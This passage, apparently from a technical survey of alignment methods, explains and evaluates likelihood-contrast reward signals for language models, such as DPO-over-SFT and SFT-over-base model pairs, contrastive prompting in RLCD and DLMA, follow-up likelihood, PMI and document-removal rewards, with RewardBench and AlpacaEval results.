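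The third row helps explain the second. Each answer's DPO-over-base score is the sum of its DPO-over-SFT and SFT-over-base scores. On safety, the DPO-over-SFT score ranks 82.4% of pairs correctly, while the SFT-over-base score ranks 52.8% correctly, which is close to guessing. Adding the SFT-over-base score reverses a correct ranking only when it favours the wrong answer by more than the DPO-over-SFT score favours the right one. This must have happened often, because accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

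OpenHermes's supervised training may have caused this. Training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones. The SFT-over-base contrast would then favour compliance in some pairs where the better answer is a refusal. Using an SFT model as the denominator removes this effect, because the numerator model has had the same supervised training.

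Xu and colleagues' two pieces of advice therefore conflict for these models. Maximizing the ArenaHard gap means using the base model as the denominator, while using the model the numerator was trained from means choosing the SFT model. The SFT model did better here, but the base model did better in the experiment with Chen and colleagues' models. Together, these results suggest that the better denominator depends on what the supervised stage taught, which the ArenaHard gap does not measure.

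The 77.2% is probably somewhat optimistic for a pair chosen in advance, because Xu and colleagues selected this pair partly for its high RewardBench score. When asked to judge the answers, the same DPO model scored 50.0%, no better than chance, even with written criteria. That gap is too large for the selection to explain, so the model's probabilities contained information about preferences that its verdicts did not reflect. However, a 7-billion-parameter model from that period is a weak judge, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

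### Training a model on the labels

A score that ranks benchmark pairs well can still produce poor training data, so Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from the Hermes contrasts. They used the same 32 stored answers per UltraFeedback prompt for every scoring method, changing only the labels. They trained with SimPO, which raises the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer above that of the dispreferred one by a set margin, without a reference model. For comparison, they also used labels from ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, a trained reward model that was then second on the RewardBench leaderboard.

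| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | ArenaHard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9 | 40.1 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| SFT over base | 23.3 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 8.3 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 8.0 |

Labels from the DPO-over-SFT contrast raised the length-controlled win rate by 17 points and the ArenaHard score by 12. Both scoring models were Mistral models that Xu and colleagues call relatively weak. They still helped improve a Llama model with a different tokenizer, because the model that writes the answers does not need to share the scoring models' tokenizer.

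The comparison with the trained reward model is mixed. The model trained on ArmoRM's labels scored 15 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while the model trained on the contrast's labels scored 4 points higher on ArenaHard. These ArenaHard win rates are not adjusted for length, and the contrast-trained model wrote answers about a fifth longer, so some of its lead could come from the judge preferring longer answers. Sampling error could account for more of the lead, since Chen and colleagues report 95% intervals on ArenaHard of about 2 points in either direction for similar models, which makes the difference between two models uncertain by about 3 points. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, all four models were within 0.3 points of one another.

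These results support the claim that a well-chosen pair of existing models can supply labels that substantially improve a chat model that has already been extensively tuned. They do not establish that the labels are as good as those from a strong trained reward model, since the larger of the two differences favours ArmoRM. Xu and colleagues also report only one result for each source of labels, for one model and one set of prompts.

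The SFT-over-base contrast ranked 67.0% of RewardBench pairs correctly, well above chance, but training on its labels barely changed the model. The two answers in a RewardBench pair often differ plainly, whereas best-of-32 labelling has to find the best of 32 answers from the same capable model. All 32 read like instruction-following answers, so a contrast that mostly detects that quality can do little to separate them.

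### SFT over base as a training reward

A year later, the same kind of contrast worked much better in a different setting. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B base models on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 example answers. They then continued training with PPO, using the contrast between the fine-tuned (SFT) model and the base model as the reward. They used no preference labels at any stage.

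The theory of tuning gives a precise description of what this reward asks for. Let p₁ be the SFT model and p₂ the base model. If the penalty for drifting has strength λ and is measured from the SFT model, as is usual, the ideal result is

p(y | x) ∝ p₁(y | x) · [p₁(y | x) / p₂(y | x)]^(1/λ)

The trained model moves further in the direction supervised training had already moved it. Zhang and colleagues used values of 0.2 and 0.5 for λ. A value of 0.5 squares the ratio. If supervised training had doubled the probability of one answer and left another's unchanged, training on the contrast would ideally multiply the first answer's probability, relative to the second's, by a further factor of 4.

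For Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4. Running supervised training for six passes over the data instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% for PPO with a publicly available trained reward model. However, the Llama model's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both figures are too close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options to be strong evidence of what the model knows.

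The difference from Xu and colleagues' near-zero result probably comes from where the trained models started. Zhang and colleagues' models had only just completed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training with the contrast raised their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores from about 9% to about 12%. Xu and colleagues' model started at 22.9%, after Meta's full training programme. Another step in the direction from base to SFT can still help a model at the SFT stage, but a model well past that stage may have little left to learn from it. The starting point is not the only possible explanation, because the two studies also used different training algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues took the contrast from the same model they then trained.

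Zhang and colleagues found that the contrast worked better when the supervised data overlapped with the prompts used for PPO. They expanded the supervised data with 9,000 GPT-4 answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and the contrast then raised the Llama model's IFEval accuracy from 31.5% to 45.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, its raw win rate rose from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%, so the apparent gain in conversation came mostly from longer answers. They also warn that the reward generalizes poorly if the base model is small, the example answers are of low quality, or the supervised stage overfits.

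Length caused a more serious failure when the reward was assigned token by token. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, and the reward for the token that ends an answer did not stand out, so the model learned to keep writing. Assigning the whole sum to the final token stopped answers from growing longer. The total reward for a finished answer is the same under both schemes, so the change must have affected how PPO assigns credit to individual tokens. The sum could still contain an incentive to write longer answers.

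### Transferring a small pair's contrast to a large model

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, obtained large gains from a pair of models with almost no gap in strength, although the strong-over-weak rule treats the size of that gap as decisive. They ran DPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, which raised its ArenaHard score only from 2.4 to 4.0. They then trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct using the likelihood contrast between the small model after DPO and the same model before it.

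Their method does not rank answers. For each answer in an existing dataset, it adjusts the large model so that its own contrast with its starting point matches the small pair's contrast. It minimizes

[γ · (large model's contrast) − (small pair's contrast)]² / (number of tokens)

A γ below 1 amplifies the small model's shift in log-probabilities. At γ = 0.1, which worked best in a dialogue experiment, the large model's log-probabilities should move ten times as far from their starting values as the small model's did.

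The 7B model's ArenaHard score rose from 39.7 to 49.6. Running DPO directly on the model with the same UltraFeedback data gave a score of 39.3. A contrast from a 0.5B model raised the 7B model's score to 45.0, even though the 0.5B model had shown no improvement from its own DPO training. A model may be too small to write better answers after tuning, but the change in its probabilities can still show which answers the tuning favoured. ArenaHard scores would not reflect that change because they measure only what a model writes.

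Zhu and colleagues also checked the method against a known reward. They used PPO to train a small model to write summaries with lengths from 20 to 30, then transferred the contrast between this model and the base model to a 7B model. The 7B model met the length target about as often as one trained directly with PPO, so the contrast had captured the rule, though the rule was very simple.

Results still varied widely between pairs. Zhu and colleagues first gave the 7B base model supervised training, then applied the contrast between a small DPO model and its SFT reference, which raised the ArenaHard score from 5.3 to 29.0. In another experiment, they skipped the supervised stage and applied the contrast between the official Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and its base model, and the score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. The official instruct model went through several training stages, so this pair resembles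 the ones that did badly in Xu and colleagues' work. Zhu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the missing supervised stage in the large model. Since both the pair and the starting point changed, the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

### Choosing the numerator and denominator

The safest first choice is to compare a preference-tuned model with the checkpoint from which its preference tuning began. This contrast isolates the effect of training on comparisons between answers, and it had the best overall score among the Hermes contrasts. However, its score reflects only what those comparisons rewarded, including any biases in them. Two successive rounds of self-labelled training make a poor contrast, because the later round may have added little except a correction for length.

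Many developers release only a base model and a final model, so researchers cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised training. Such a pair may still rank ordinary chat answers well, as the DPO model and its base did at 89.9%, but the Hermes results are a reason to distrust it on requests a model should refuse.

If all three checkpoints are available, comparing the options takes little compute. One scoring pass under each model gives three log-probabilities per answer, and subtracting them in pairs gives all three contrasts. The user can then choose a denominator for each kind of prompt. With the Hermes models, for instance, the base model would be the better choice for hard chat and the SFT model for safety.

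## Comparing one answer under two instructions

With only one model, users can still compute a contrast by scoring the answer under two instructions, one asking for good behaviour (c₊) and one asking for bad behaviour (c₋). The score S(x, y) is the answer's log-probability under c₊ minus its log-probability under c₋. One model can score harmlessness, helpfulness or concision this way, but the result depends on how a few words change its probabilities, and those changes may not match the criterion the user intended.

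### Grades, answer pairs and probabilities

Cai and colleagues describe three ways to turn a prompt into a reward:

| Approach | What the model does | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Reads an answer and writes a grade | The grade |
| Contrastive prompting | Writes one answer under c₊ and another under c₋ | Which instruction produced each answer |
| Contrastive scoring | Assigns an existing answer a probability under c₊ and under c₋ | The difference in log-probability |

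Direct and contrastive prompting rely on what the model writes, so a weak model may give a poor grade or ignore an instruction. Cai and colleagues suggest that probabilities are more sensitive, since an instruction can make a harmful sentence less likely without changing what the model writes.

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used contrastive prompting to get pairs of answers from LLaMA-7B, a base model. They put a short description in brackets just before the assistant's reply, such as "harmless response" in one prompt (c₊) and "harmful response" in the other. They always labelled the answer written under c₊ as preferred, then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to tune LLaMA-7B with PPO.

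The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), samples both answers from the same prompt and asks a model which is better. The two answers are often about equally good, so a weak model has trouble judging between them. GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model to the RLAIF model in 84.8% of harmlessness comparisons when LLaMA-7B produced the training data, and in 60.3% when LLaMA-30B did. Even so, the 7B version of RLCD's preference model agreed with human labels on only 52.4% of harmlessness pairs and 64.4% of helpfulness pairs.

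RLCD labels the answer written under c₊ as the better one without checking that it is. Sampling is random, so the model sometimes writes a harmless answer under c₋ or a harmful one under c₊, and the pair then gets the wrong label.

### How DLMA scores its own pairs

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, added contrastive scoring as a check. Their method, DLMA, has three steps:

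1. For each question, sample an answer a₁ under c₊ and an answer a₂ under c₋.
2. Score both answers under both instructions and compute the self-rewarding score, R = S(x, a₁) − S(x, a₂).
3. Tune the model on the pair with a version of DPO that takes R into account.

The main experiments used RLCD's wording. For harmlessness, c₊ asked for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and c₋ for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response".

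In the third step, let Δ be the implicit reward of a₁ minus that of a₂, before multiplying by β. The loss is

−log σ(β · Δ − β₁ · R)

Setting β₁ to zero gives ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.2, and limited R to between −40 and 40. The score acts as a margin. A pair with R = 30 lowers the value inside σ by 6, so Δ must reach 60 before that value returns to zero. Each update's strength is proportional to σ(β₁ · R − β · Δ). At the start of training, when Δ is zero, this factor is 0.998 for a pair with R = 30, 0.5 for R = 0 and 0.23 for R = −6.

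Liu and colleagues justify the score by hypothesizing that a token that improves an answer on some attribute, such as harmlessness, should be more probable under c₊ than under c₋. In their example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the answer begins "That is". As the next token, "not" would lead towards a safer answer, so it should be more probable under c₊, while "good" should be more probable under c₋.

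Their derivation needs more than this difference in direction. It assumes that for any attribute there is a pair of instructions for which

P(the answer is better with token v than without it) = p(v | c₊) / [p(v | c₊) + p(v | c₋)]

Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the left-hand side gives

log [p(v | c₊) / p(v | c₋)] = reward after v − reward before v

As in the odds-of-success argument, the intermediate terms cancel over a whole answer, so R equals the difference in reward between the two answers. This argument has the same weakness, because nothing guarantees that two written instructions produce the required probabilities. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumptions may be too strong.

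The DLMA paper tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. GPT-4 compared answers to 2,000 test prompts from each of three datasets, and could declare a tie. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the 7B model trained with DLMA won 55% of comparisons with the same model before DLMA training and lost 8%. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, it won 46% and lost 15%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it also won 45% and lost 34% against a model tuned with DPO on the dataset's human labels. Against PPO with human labels, the result was 40% to 38%, which is too close to show which is better.

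### When rescoring corrects a label

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the score would reverse RLCD's label. The prompt asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. The model suggested telling the person that you never loved them when given c₊, and cutting onions when given c₋. RLCD would label the cruel answer as preferred because it came from c₊, but R was −6.0, which favors the onion answer. If we knew that each instruction had produced one of the answers but not which, this score would correspond to odds of about 400 to 1 that the onion answer came from c₊.

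Rescoring can correct this kind of error because it came from sampling. The model happened to sample an unusual answer under each instruction, but its probabilities still linked the cruel suggestion to c₋. If the model's probabilities link the wrong quality with an instruction, the score cannot correct the label. Reversing labels therefore helps only if the score is right on more than half of the pairs where it disagrees with the original label.

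Every update under DLMA's loss raises a₁ relative to a₂. A negative R weakens the update but does not reverse the labels. At R = −6, the initial update is less than half as strong as in ordinary DPO, and at the limit of −40 it almost disappears. Weakening the update is a cautious choice that can help even when only about half of the pairs with negative scores are labeled correctly.

Without its score, DLMA is ordinary DPO trained on RLCD's labels, so comparing DLMA with and without the score isolates the effect of rescoring. The full method won 30% of comparisons and lost 17%, with 53% tied. Writing the two answers under opposed instructions produced a larger gain. DLMA won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that used the same prompt for both answers.

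Yang and colleagues also tried correcting RLCD's labels, but by asking the model to judge the answers. With LLaMA-7B as the judge, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, that share fell to 54.6%, and the model trained on the new labels won 63.6% of story outline comparisons. Whether to replace the original labels therefore depends on how accurate the new ones are.

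### Answers that the model did not write

Liu and colleagues compared direct prompting with contrastive scoring on two kinds of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs: those that came with the dataset and those the model wrote under c₊ and c₋. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with human labels. The results for the model-written pairs are based on 1,000 labelled pairs.

| Scoring method | Pairs from the dataset | Pairs the model wrote |
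|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, direct prompting | 52.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama2-70B, direct prompting | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama2-7B, contrastive scoring | 51.0 | 79.4 |
| Llama2-13B, contrastive scoring | 53.6 | 80.4 |

Using contrastive scoring, Llama2-7B ranked pairs of its own answers better than a model ten times its size did by direct prompting, but it did no better than guessing on the dataset's pairs.

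The 79.4% should be compared with a higher baseline than 50%, however. When a₁ comes from c₊ and a₂ from c₋, R is positive on average by construction, because each answer tends to be more probable under the instruction that produced it. The score therefore agrees with RLCD's label most of the time, and some of its accuracy comes from that agreement. Low positive scores were also weak evidence that the answer written under c₊ was better. GPT-4 preferred that answer in only 35% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with R between 0 and 10, compared with 80% of pairs with R above 30.

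Liu and colleagues removed this problem in another experiment by sampling both answers from the same prompt and using the opposed instructions only for scoring. GPT-4's preferences still followed the score, so the score carries some information about quality beyond which instruction produced the answer. They suggest that the score works on a model's own answers because those are alike in most other respects. Answers from elsewhere may differ in many ways that also affect the score.

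A follow-up, *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It used the same kind of contrast to weight some tokens more than others in DPO. On existing preference datasets, it performed about as well as ordinary DPO, with GPT-4 win rates between 47.6% and 52.4% across two models and two datasets. When the training data were answers that Llama2-7B had written under opposed instructions, a safety classifier passed 68.3% of the tuned model's responses, compared with 57.8% for RLCD and 49.8% for ordinary DPO. Computing the token weights from two models trained with DPO in opposite directions raised the pass rate to 81.3%.

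But the score can work on other models' answers. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu and colleagues used one Mistral model to compute each answer's log-probability with a set of safety guidelines, then subtracted its log-probability without them. This ranked 82.3% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, although the model had written none of the answers. Many of those pairs compare a refusal with a harmful reply, which may be a clearer difference than those in PKU-SafeRLHF. In the other three categories, the score ranked only 50% to 58% of pairs correctly, so the safety guidelines helped little outside safety.

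### What a pair of instructions measures

A contrast score measures which instruction an answer is more likely to have come from, so it is affected by any feature that is more common under one instruction than the other. If c₊ is also more formal than c₋, the score will favour formal answers. If c₊ leads the model to write longer answers, the score may favour long ones.

Small effects of this kind add up over a long answer. Suppose a difference in tone makes each token of a polite answer 2% more probable under c₊ on average. Over 500 tokens, this adds about 10 to the score, enough to outweigh the −6.0 in the onion example and reverse the ranking again.

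Yang and colleagues therefore recommend wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, ideally changing only the words that name the attribute. They think this is often more important than choosing strongly opposed instructions. Matched wording does not completely isolate the attribute, though, since asking for a "helpful" answer may still produce a longer one than asking for an "unhelpful" one.

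Liu and colleagues also tried a poorly matched pair of instructions. The positive one listed ten principles, including political neutrality and respect for copyright, while the much shorter negative one only asked for helpful, detailed answers. They report results similar to those from RLCD's short phrases. This suggests that matching the instructions matters less when the model has written both answers, but it doesn't show that the two pairs measure the same thing.

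A model may also copy wording from its instructions. In one of DLMA's examples, the user wants to break up someone's marriage, and the answer written under c₋ includes the phrase "as an AI I am able to generate content". This closely follows a negative prompt described by Liu and colleagues, which tells the model it can "generate any kind of content". The copied phrase probably accounts for some of the pair's score of 29.9, because it would be much more likely under c₋ whether or not the advice was harmful.

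Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used such contrasts to steer a model while it writes. *Drift* (2025) compares "You are an AI assistant." with versions that add a trait, such as "You are a creative AI assistant.", so the wording differs only slightly. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025), rewards based on personalized principles spread further from zero than rewards based on general ones. Anyone adding up scores for several criteria may therefore need to rescale them to keep the instruction that shifts the probabilities most from dominating the total.

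*EXACT* (2026) treats any change of prompt as defining an implicit reward, although a prompt does not tune the model towards one. Other methods adjust the calculation. *PromptCD* (2026) multiplies the negative log-probability by an adjustable weight γ before subtracting it. This can be rewritten as

log p₊ − γ · log p₋ = γ · (log p₊ − log p₋) + (1 − γ) · log p₊

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities under the two instructions. A weight below 1 therefore mixes the contrast with ordinary likelihood. This discourages text that is improbable under both instructions, but brings back some of the preference for stock phrases.

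*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores steps in mathematical solutions by averaging over four differently worded prompts, because language models are sensitive to phrasing. Averaging reduces the effect of any one wording, but it cannot remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a more formal tone in every positive instruction.

### Giving two models the same instruction

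Xu and colleagues got better results by combining an instruction with their strong and weak models. They added the same domain instruction, T, to the prompt for both:

S(x, y) = log p_strong(y | T, x) − log p_weak(y | T, x)

Adding the instruction T changes an answer's score by the increase in its log-probability under the strong model minus the increase under the weak one. If T changed both log-probabilities by the same amount, the score would stay the same, so the gain must come from T affecting the two models differently.

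Xu and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions, for safety, for code and mathematics, and for hard chat, and included worked examples with a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation in each. A separate model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, selected the instructions for each prompt, and ordinary chat prompts received none. The table gives RewardBench accuracies for the DPO-over-SFT pair. Several of the published overall figures differ from the average of the four categories by up to 0.7 points.

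| Instruction for both models | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| "You are a helpful AI assistant." | 91.1 | 60.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety set for every prompt | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Code and mathematics set for every prompt | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 83.0 |
| Hard-chat set for every prompt | 89.1 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 83.5 |
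| Set chosen automatically | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |

Automatic selection raised overall accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, and safety accuracy from 82.4% to 91.0%. But matching the instruction to the domain explains little of the gain. Using the hard-chat set for every prompt did slightly better overall than automatic selection, and the code and mathematics set raised safety accuracy to 89.9%. More than half of the overall improvement came from a single generic sentence, which added 14 points in reasoning.

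Xu and colleagues also fitted the instructions to RewardBench to some extent. The three sets correspond to three of its four categories, and they used no instruction for the fourth, ordinary chat, because that scored best. They added the safety guidelines one at a time and checked each result on the same benchmark. The fourth guideline raised safety accuracy from 90.2% to 91.6%, and they dropped a fifth because it lowered accuracy to 87.8%. They acknowledge that the differences between their worked examples could reflect noise and overfitting to 2,850 test items.

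A further test suggests that most of the safety gain is real. Xu and colleagues had a language model propose guidelines and kept those that improved accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate dataset. With worked examples added, these guidelines scored 89.8% on RewardBench safety, preserving 7.4 of the 8.6 points gained. But this procedure requires labelled pairs, so it loses part of the method's main advantage.

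The improvement was much smaller when Xu and colleagues used the scores to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Instruction used in labelling | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 | 34.6 |
| Set chosen automatically | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 | 37.4 |
| Safety set for every prompt | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 | 39.4 |
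| Code and mathematics set for every prompt | 36.0 | 33.1 | 1,853 | 30.4 |

Choosing instructions automatically raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.8 points over using none. It raised the unadjusted ArenaHard score by 2.8 points, but the answers were also longer. The weaker SFT-over-base pair benefited more. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.3% to 27.5%, and its ArenaHard score rose from 23.5 to 30.4.

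Applying the safety instructions to every prompt produced the longest answers, about 40% longer than with no instruction. These answers had the best ArenaHard score in the table and a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 44.7%, which fell to 30.0% after controlling for length. The instructions call for practical advice, empathy and referrals to professionals, all of which make answers longer. The contrast may have rewarded that extra text even on questions with no safety issue. This problem did not show up on RewardBench, where the same instructions had raised overall accuracy by 5 points.

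### Scoring the user's likely reply

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) puts the answer in the context and scores what the user might say next, instead of scoring the answer itself. A good answer should make "That makes perfect sense!" more likely and "That makes no sense!" less likely. The experimenters wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness and following instructions. For each quality, the score is the average log-probability of the positive replies minus that of the negative ones, and the final score averages the three.

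Bayes' rule connects this to the contrast between two instructions. If f₊ is a positive reply and f₋ a negative one, then

log p(f₊ | x, y) − log p(f₋ | x, y) = log p(y | x, f₊) − log p(y | x, f₋) + a term that depends only on x

The right-hand side compares the answer's probability given that the user will praise it with its probability given that the user will complain. Asking for a good or bad answer only approximates those conditions, whereas scoring the replies uses the model's predictions of praise and complaint. The replies are the same for every answer, so a longer answer does not add terms to the sum, though it can still score higher if the model predicts that users will praise long answers.

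With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the follow-up likelihood score ranked an average of 66.4% of pairs correctly over eight benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the answer's own log-probability. Two of the trained reward models in the comparison, PairRM and an Open Assistant model, did about as well as the score. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, averaged 76.3% on the seven benchmarks that its training data did not cover, compared with 67.5% for follow-up likelihood.

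The subtraction was essential. The positive replies alone gave 54.7%, and the negative ones alone gave 57.5%. Some conversations make any short reaction more likely, and subtracting removes much of that effect.

The experimenters also fine-tuned the scoring model on 100,000 pieces of written feedback, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had rephrased as users' replies. This raised accuracy to 71.0%, but the method then needed training data.

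Without that fine-tuning, labels from the score raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. In a comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, the Llama model reached 32.6% with follow-up labels and 41.4% with ArmoRM labels.

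## Comparing an answer with and without a document or hint

A contrast can vary the information in the context instead of the instructions. One context includes, for example, a source document, a worked solution or an error message, and the other leaves it out. In the simplest version, the information is the question itself.

### Subtracting what was likely anyway

Take the log-probability of an answer y given the question x, and subtract its log-probability without the question:

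PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the question and the answer. A language model always needs some context, so users estimate the second term with a neutral prompt, such as the word "Answer:".

In the bread example, the strong model gave the bland answer, "It depends on many factors", a log-probability of −6 and the specific answer, the diagnosis about yeast, −9. Suppose that after the neutral prompt it gives them −7 and −24. The bland answer then has a PMI of only +1, because it is about as likely after any other question, while the specific answer has a PMI of +15. The subtraction removes the credit for common wording without a second model.

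By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(x | y) − log p(x), which is how much the answer y helps in guessing the question x. PMI therefore measures how specific an answer is to its question, and a false answer can be as specific as a true one. For example, "Your bread did not rise because you baked it on a Tuesday" makes the question easy to guess, as the yeast answer does.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li et al., 2016) used this subtraction to stop chatbots from replying "I don't know" to almost everything. Subtracting all of log p(y) also penalized ordinary fluent wording, which could lead to ungrammatical replies, so the paper weighted the second term and applied it only to the first words of a reply. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman et al., 2021) applied PMI to multiple-choice questions. A model may split the probability of one idea between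 wordings such as "computer" and "PC", so a correct option can score low because a synonym is more common. Comparing each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt partly corrects for this.

The subtraction changes the ranking only when the ranked texts differ in how common they are. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) scored chains of reasoning by the log-probability of a fixed reference answer after each chain. Subtracting that answer's log-probability without any reasoning would subtract the same amount from every chain's score, so the ranking would stay the same.

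### Taking a document away

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system puts documents into the model's context, and the answer should rest on them. A fluent, correct answer may still come from what the model learned in training. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measured reliance on the documents by removing them one at a time. Their training data mark which documents support the right answer. They remove each of these in turn, recompute the answer's log-likelihood, and subtract the lowest result from the log-likelihood with every document in place:

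E(y) = log p(y | q, D) − min log p(y | q, D without d)

Here q is the question, D is the full set of documents, and the minimum runs over the supporting documents d. If an answer has a log-likelihood of −20 with everything in place, −24 without the first supporting document and −45 without the second, E is 25. The reward divides E by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, T, and ignores small values:

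R(y) = E(y) / √T if E(y) is above a positive threshold, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by √T is meant to limit verbosity. Without a length correction, the model soon wrote long, repetitive answers that ran to the generation limit, because every token that echoed a document could add to E. Dividing by T stopped answers from growing but also hindered learning. With √T, answers lengthened at first and then levelled off. This correction still favours length to some extent. Doubling an answer with equally well-supported text raises the reward by 41%, while doubling it with text that the documents do not affect lowers the reward by 29%.

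The threshold also handles conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training. Removing a document that contradicts the training can make the answer more likely, which makes E negative. Tan and colleagues set the reward to zero in such cases. They concede that this does not help when the document is wrong and what the model learned is right, because an answer that repeats the document's error still gets a higher reward. The score can also be low for a correct answer that agrees with the document, because removing the document barely changes the answer's likelihood if the model had already learned the fact.

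Tan and colleagues also tried a combined reward, to avoid rewarding answers that faithfully repeat errors. They rescaled R to between 0 and 1, then set it to 0 if the answer did not contain the reference answer. The table gives accuracies for two Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before they answered. The faithfulness test, PRGB, replaces facts with placeholders so that memory is of little use. The average covers PRGB and six other benchmarks.

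| Reward used after supervised training | 8B, average | 8B, faithfulness | 30B, average | 30B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Correct answer | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Correct answer and citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Contrast alone | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Contrast × correct answer | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The contrast alone roughly matched the reward for correct answers and citations on average and beat it on faithfulness, even though the contrast includes no check for correctness. The faithfulness advantage was less consistent when the models answered without written reasoning. The two rewards tied at 76.6 for the 8B model, and the contrast led by 2 points for the 30B model. The method still needs labels for documents, but not for answers.

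The model being trained also computed the score, so it could raise its reward either by making its answers more likely with the key document or by making them less likely without it. Both happened at first, but the likelihood with the document soon levelled off, while the likelihood without it kept falling. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model relying less on memory and more on the documents. The model's accuracy with no documents at all stayed about the same, so it had not lost the knowledge.

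### Scoring the passages that a model quotes

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, avoided both the labels and the moving scorer. Their model answers questions about long documents, and a prompt tells it to quote relevant passages in square brackets as it reasons. A separate, frozen model, Qwen3-4B, then scores each quoted passage s:

r(s) = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

L is the average negative log-probability per token, x is the question and c is the document. If a passage has an L of 4 on its own and 0.4 given x and c, the score r is 0.9, meaning that the context removed 90% of the uncertainty. The score is therefore the PMI per token divided by the passage's L on its own. Without that division, the model learned to quote wordy or obscure passages, which have more uncertainty to remove.

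Any verbatim quotation becomes predictable once the document is in the context, because the scoring model can copy it. Even a random string of characters copied from the document would score very highly, whether or not it had anything to do with the question. To test this, Yu and colleagues put two facts containing random identifiers in one document and asked about either the first or the second, leaving the document and both quotations unchanged. The requested fact scored higher in every example, even after they swapped the positions of the two facts.

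Splitting the contrast into two parts helps to show what this test establishes:

log p(s | x, c) − log p(s) = [log p(s | c) − log p(s)] + [log p(s | x, c) − log p(s | c)]

The first bracket is large for any surprising passage in the document, and only the second depends on the question. The two facts in the test were equally random and came from the same document, so their first brackets were nearly equal and the second bracket determined their order. The test shows that the question reliably affects the ranking, but not that irrelevant quotations score near zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant quotations can receive positive rewards. In one of their examples, the right passage scored 0.91 and a distractor scored 0.38. The total reward is the average over quotations, so adding the distractor would still lower it from 0.91 to about 0.65.

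On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, the 8B model scored 36.2%. The same model trained with the same quoting prompt but without the contrast scored 31.8%. The first model scored between 35.8% and 37.8% when evaluated again with different random seeds, so randomness in sampling the answers is unlikely to explain the gap. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the training.

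### Hints for scoring an answer already written

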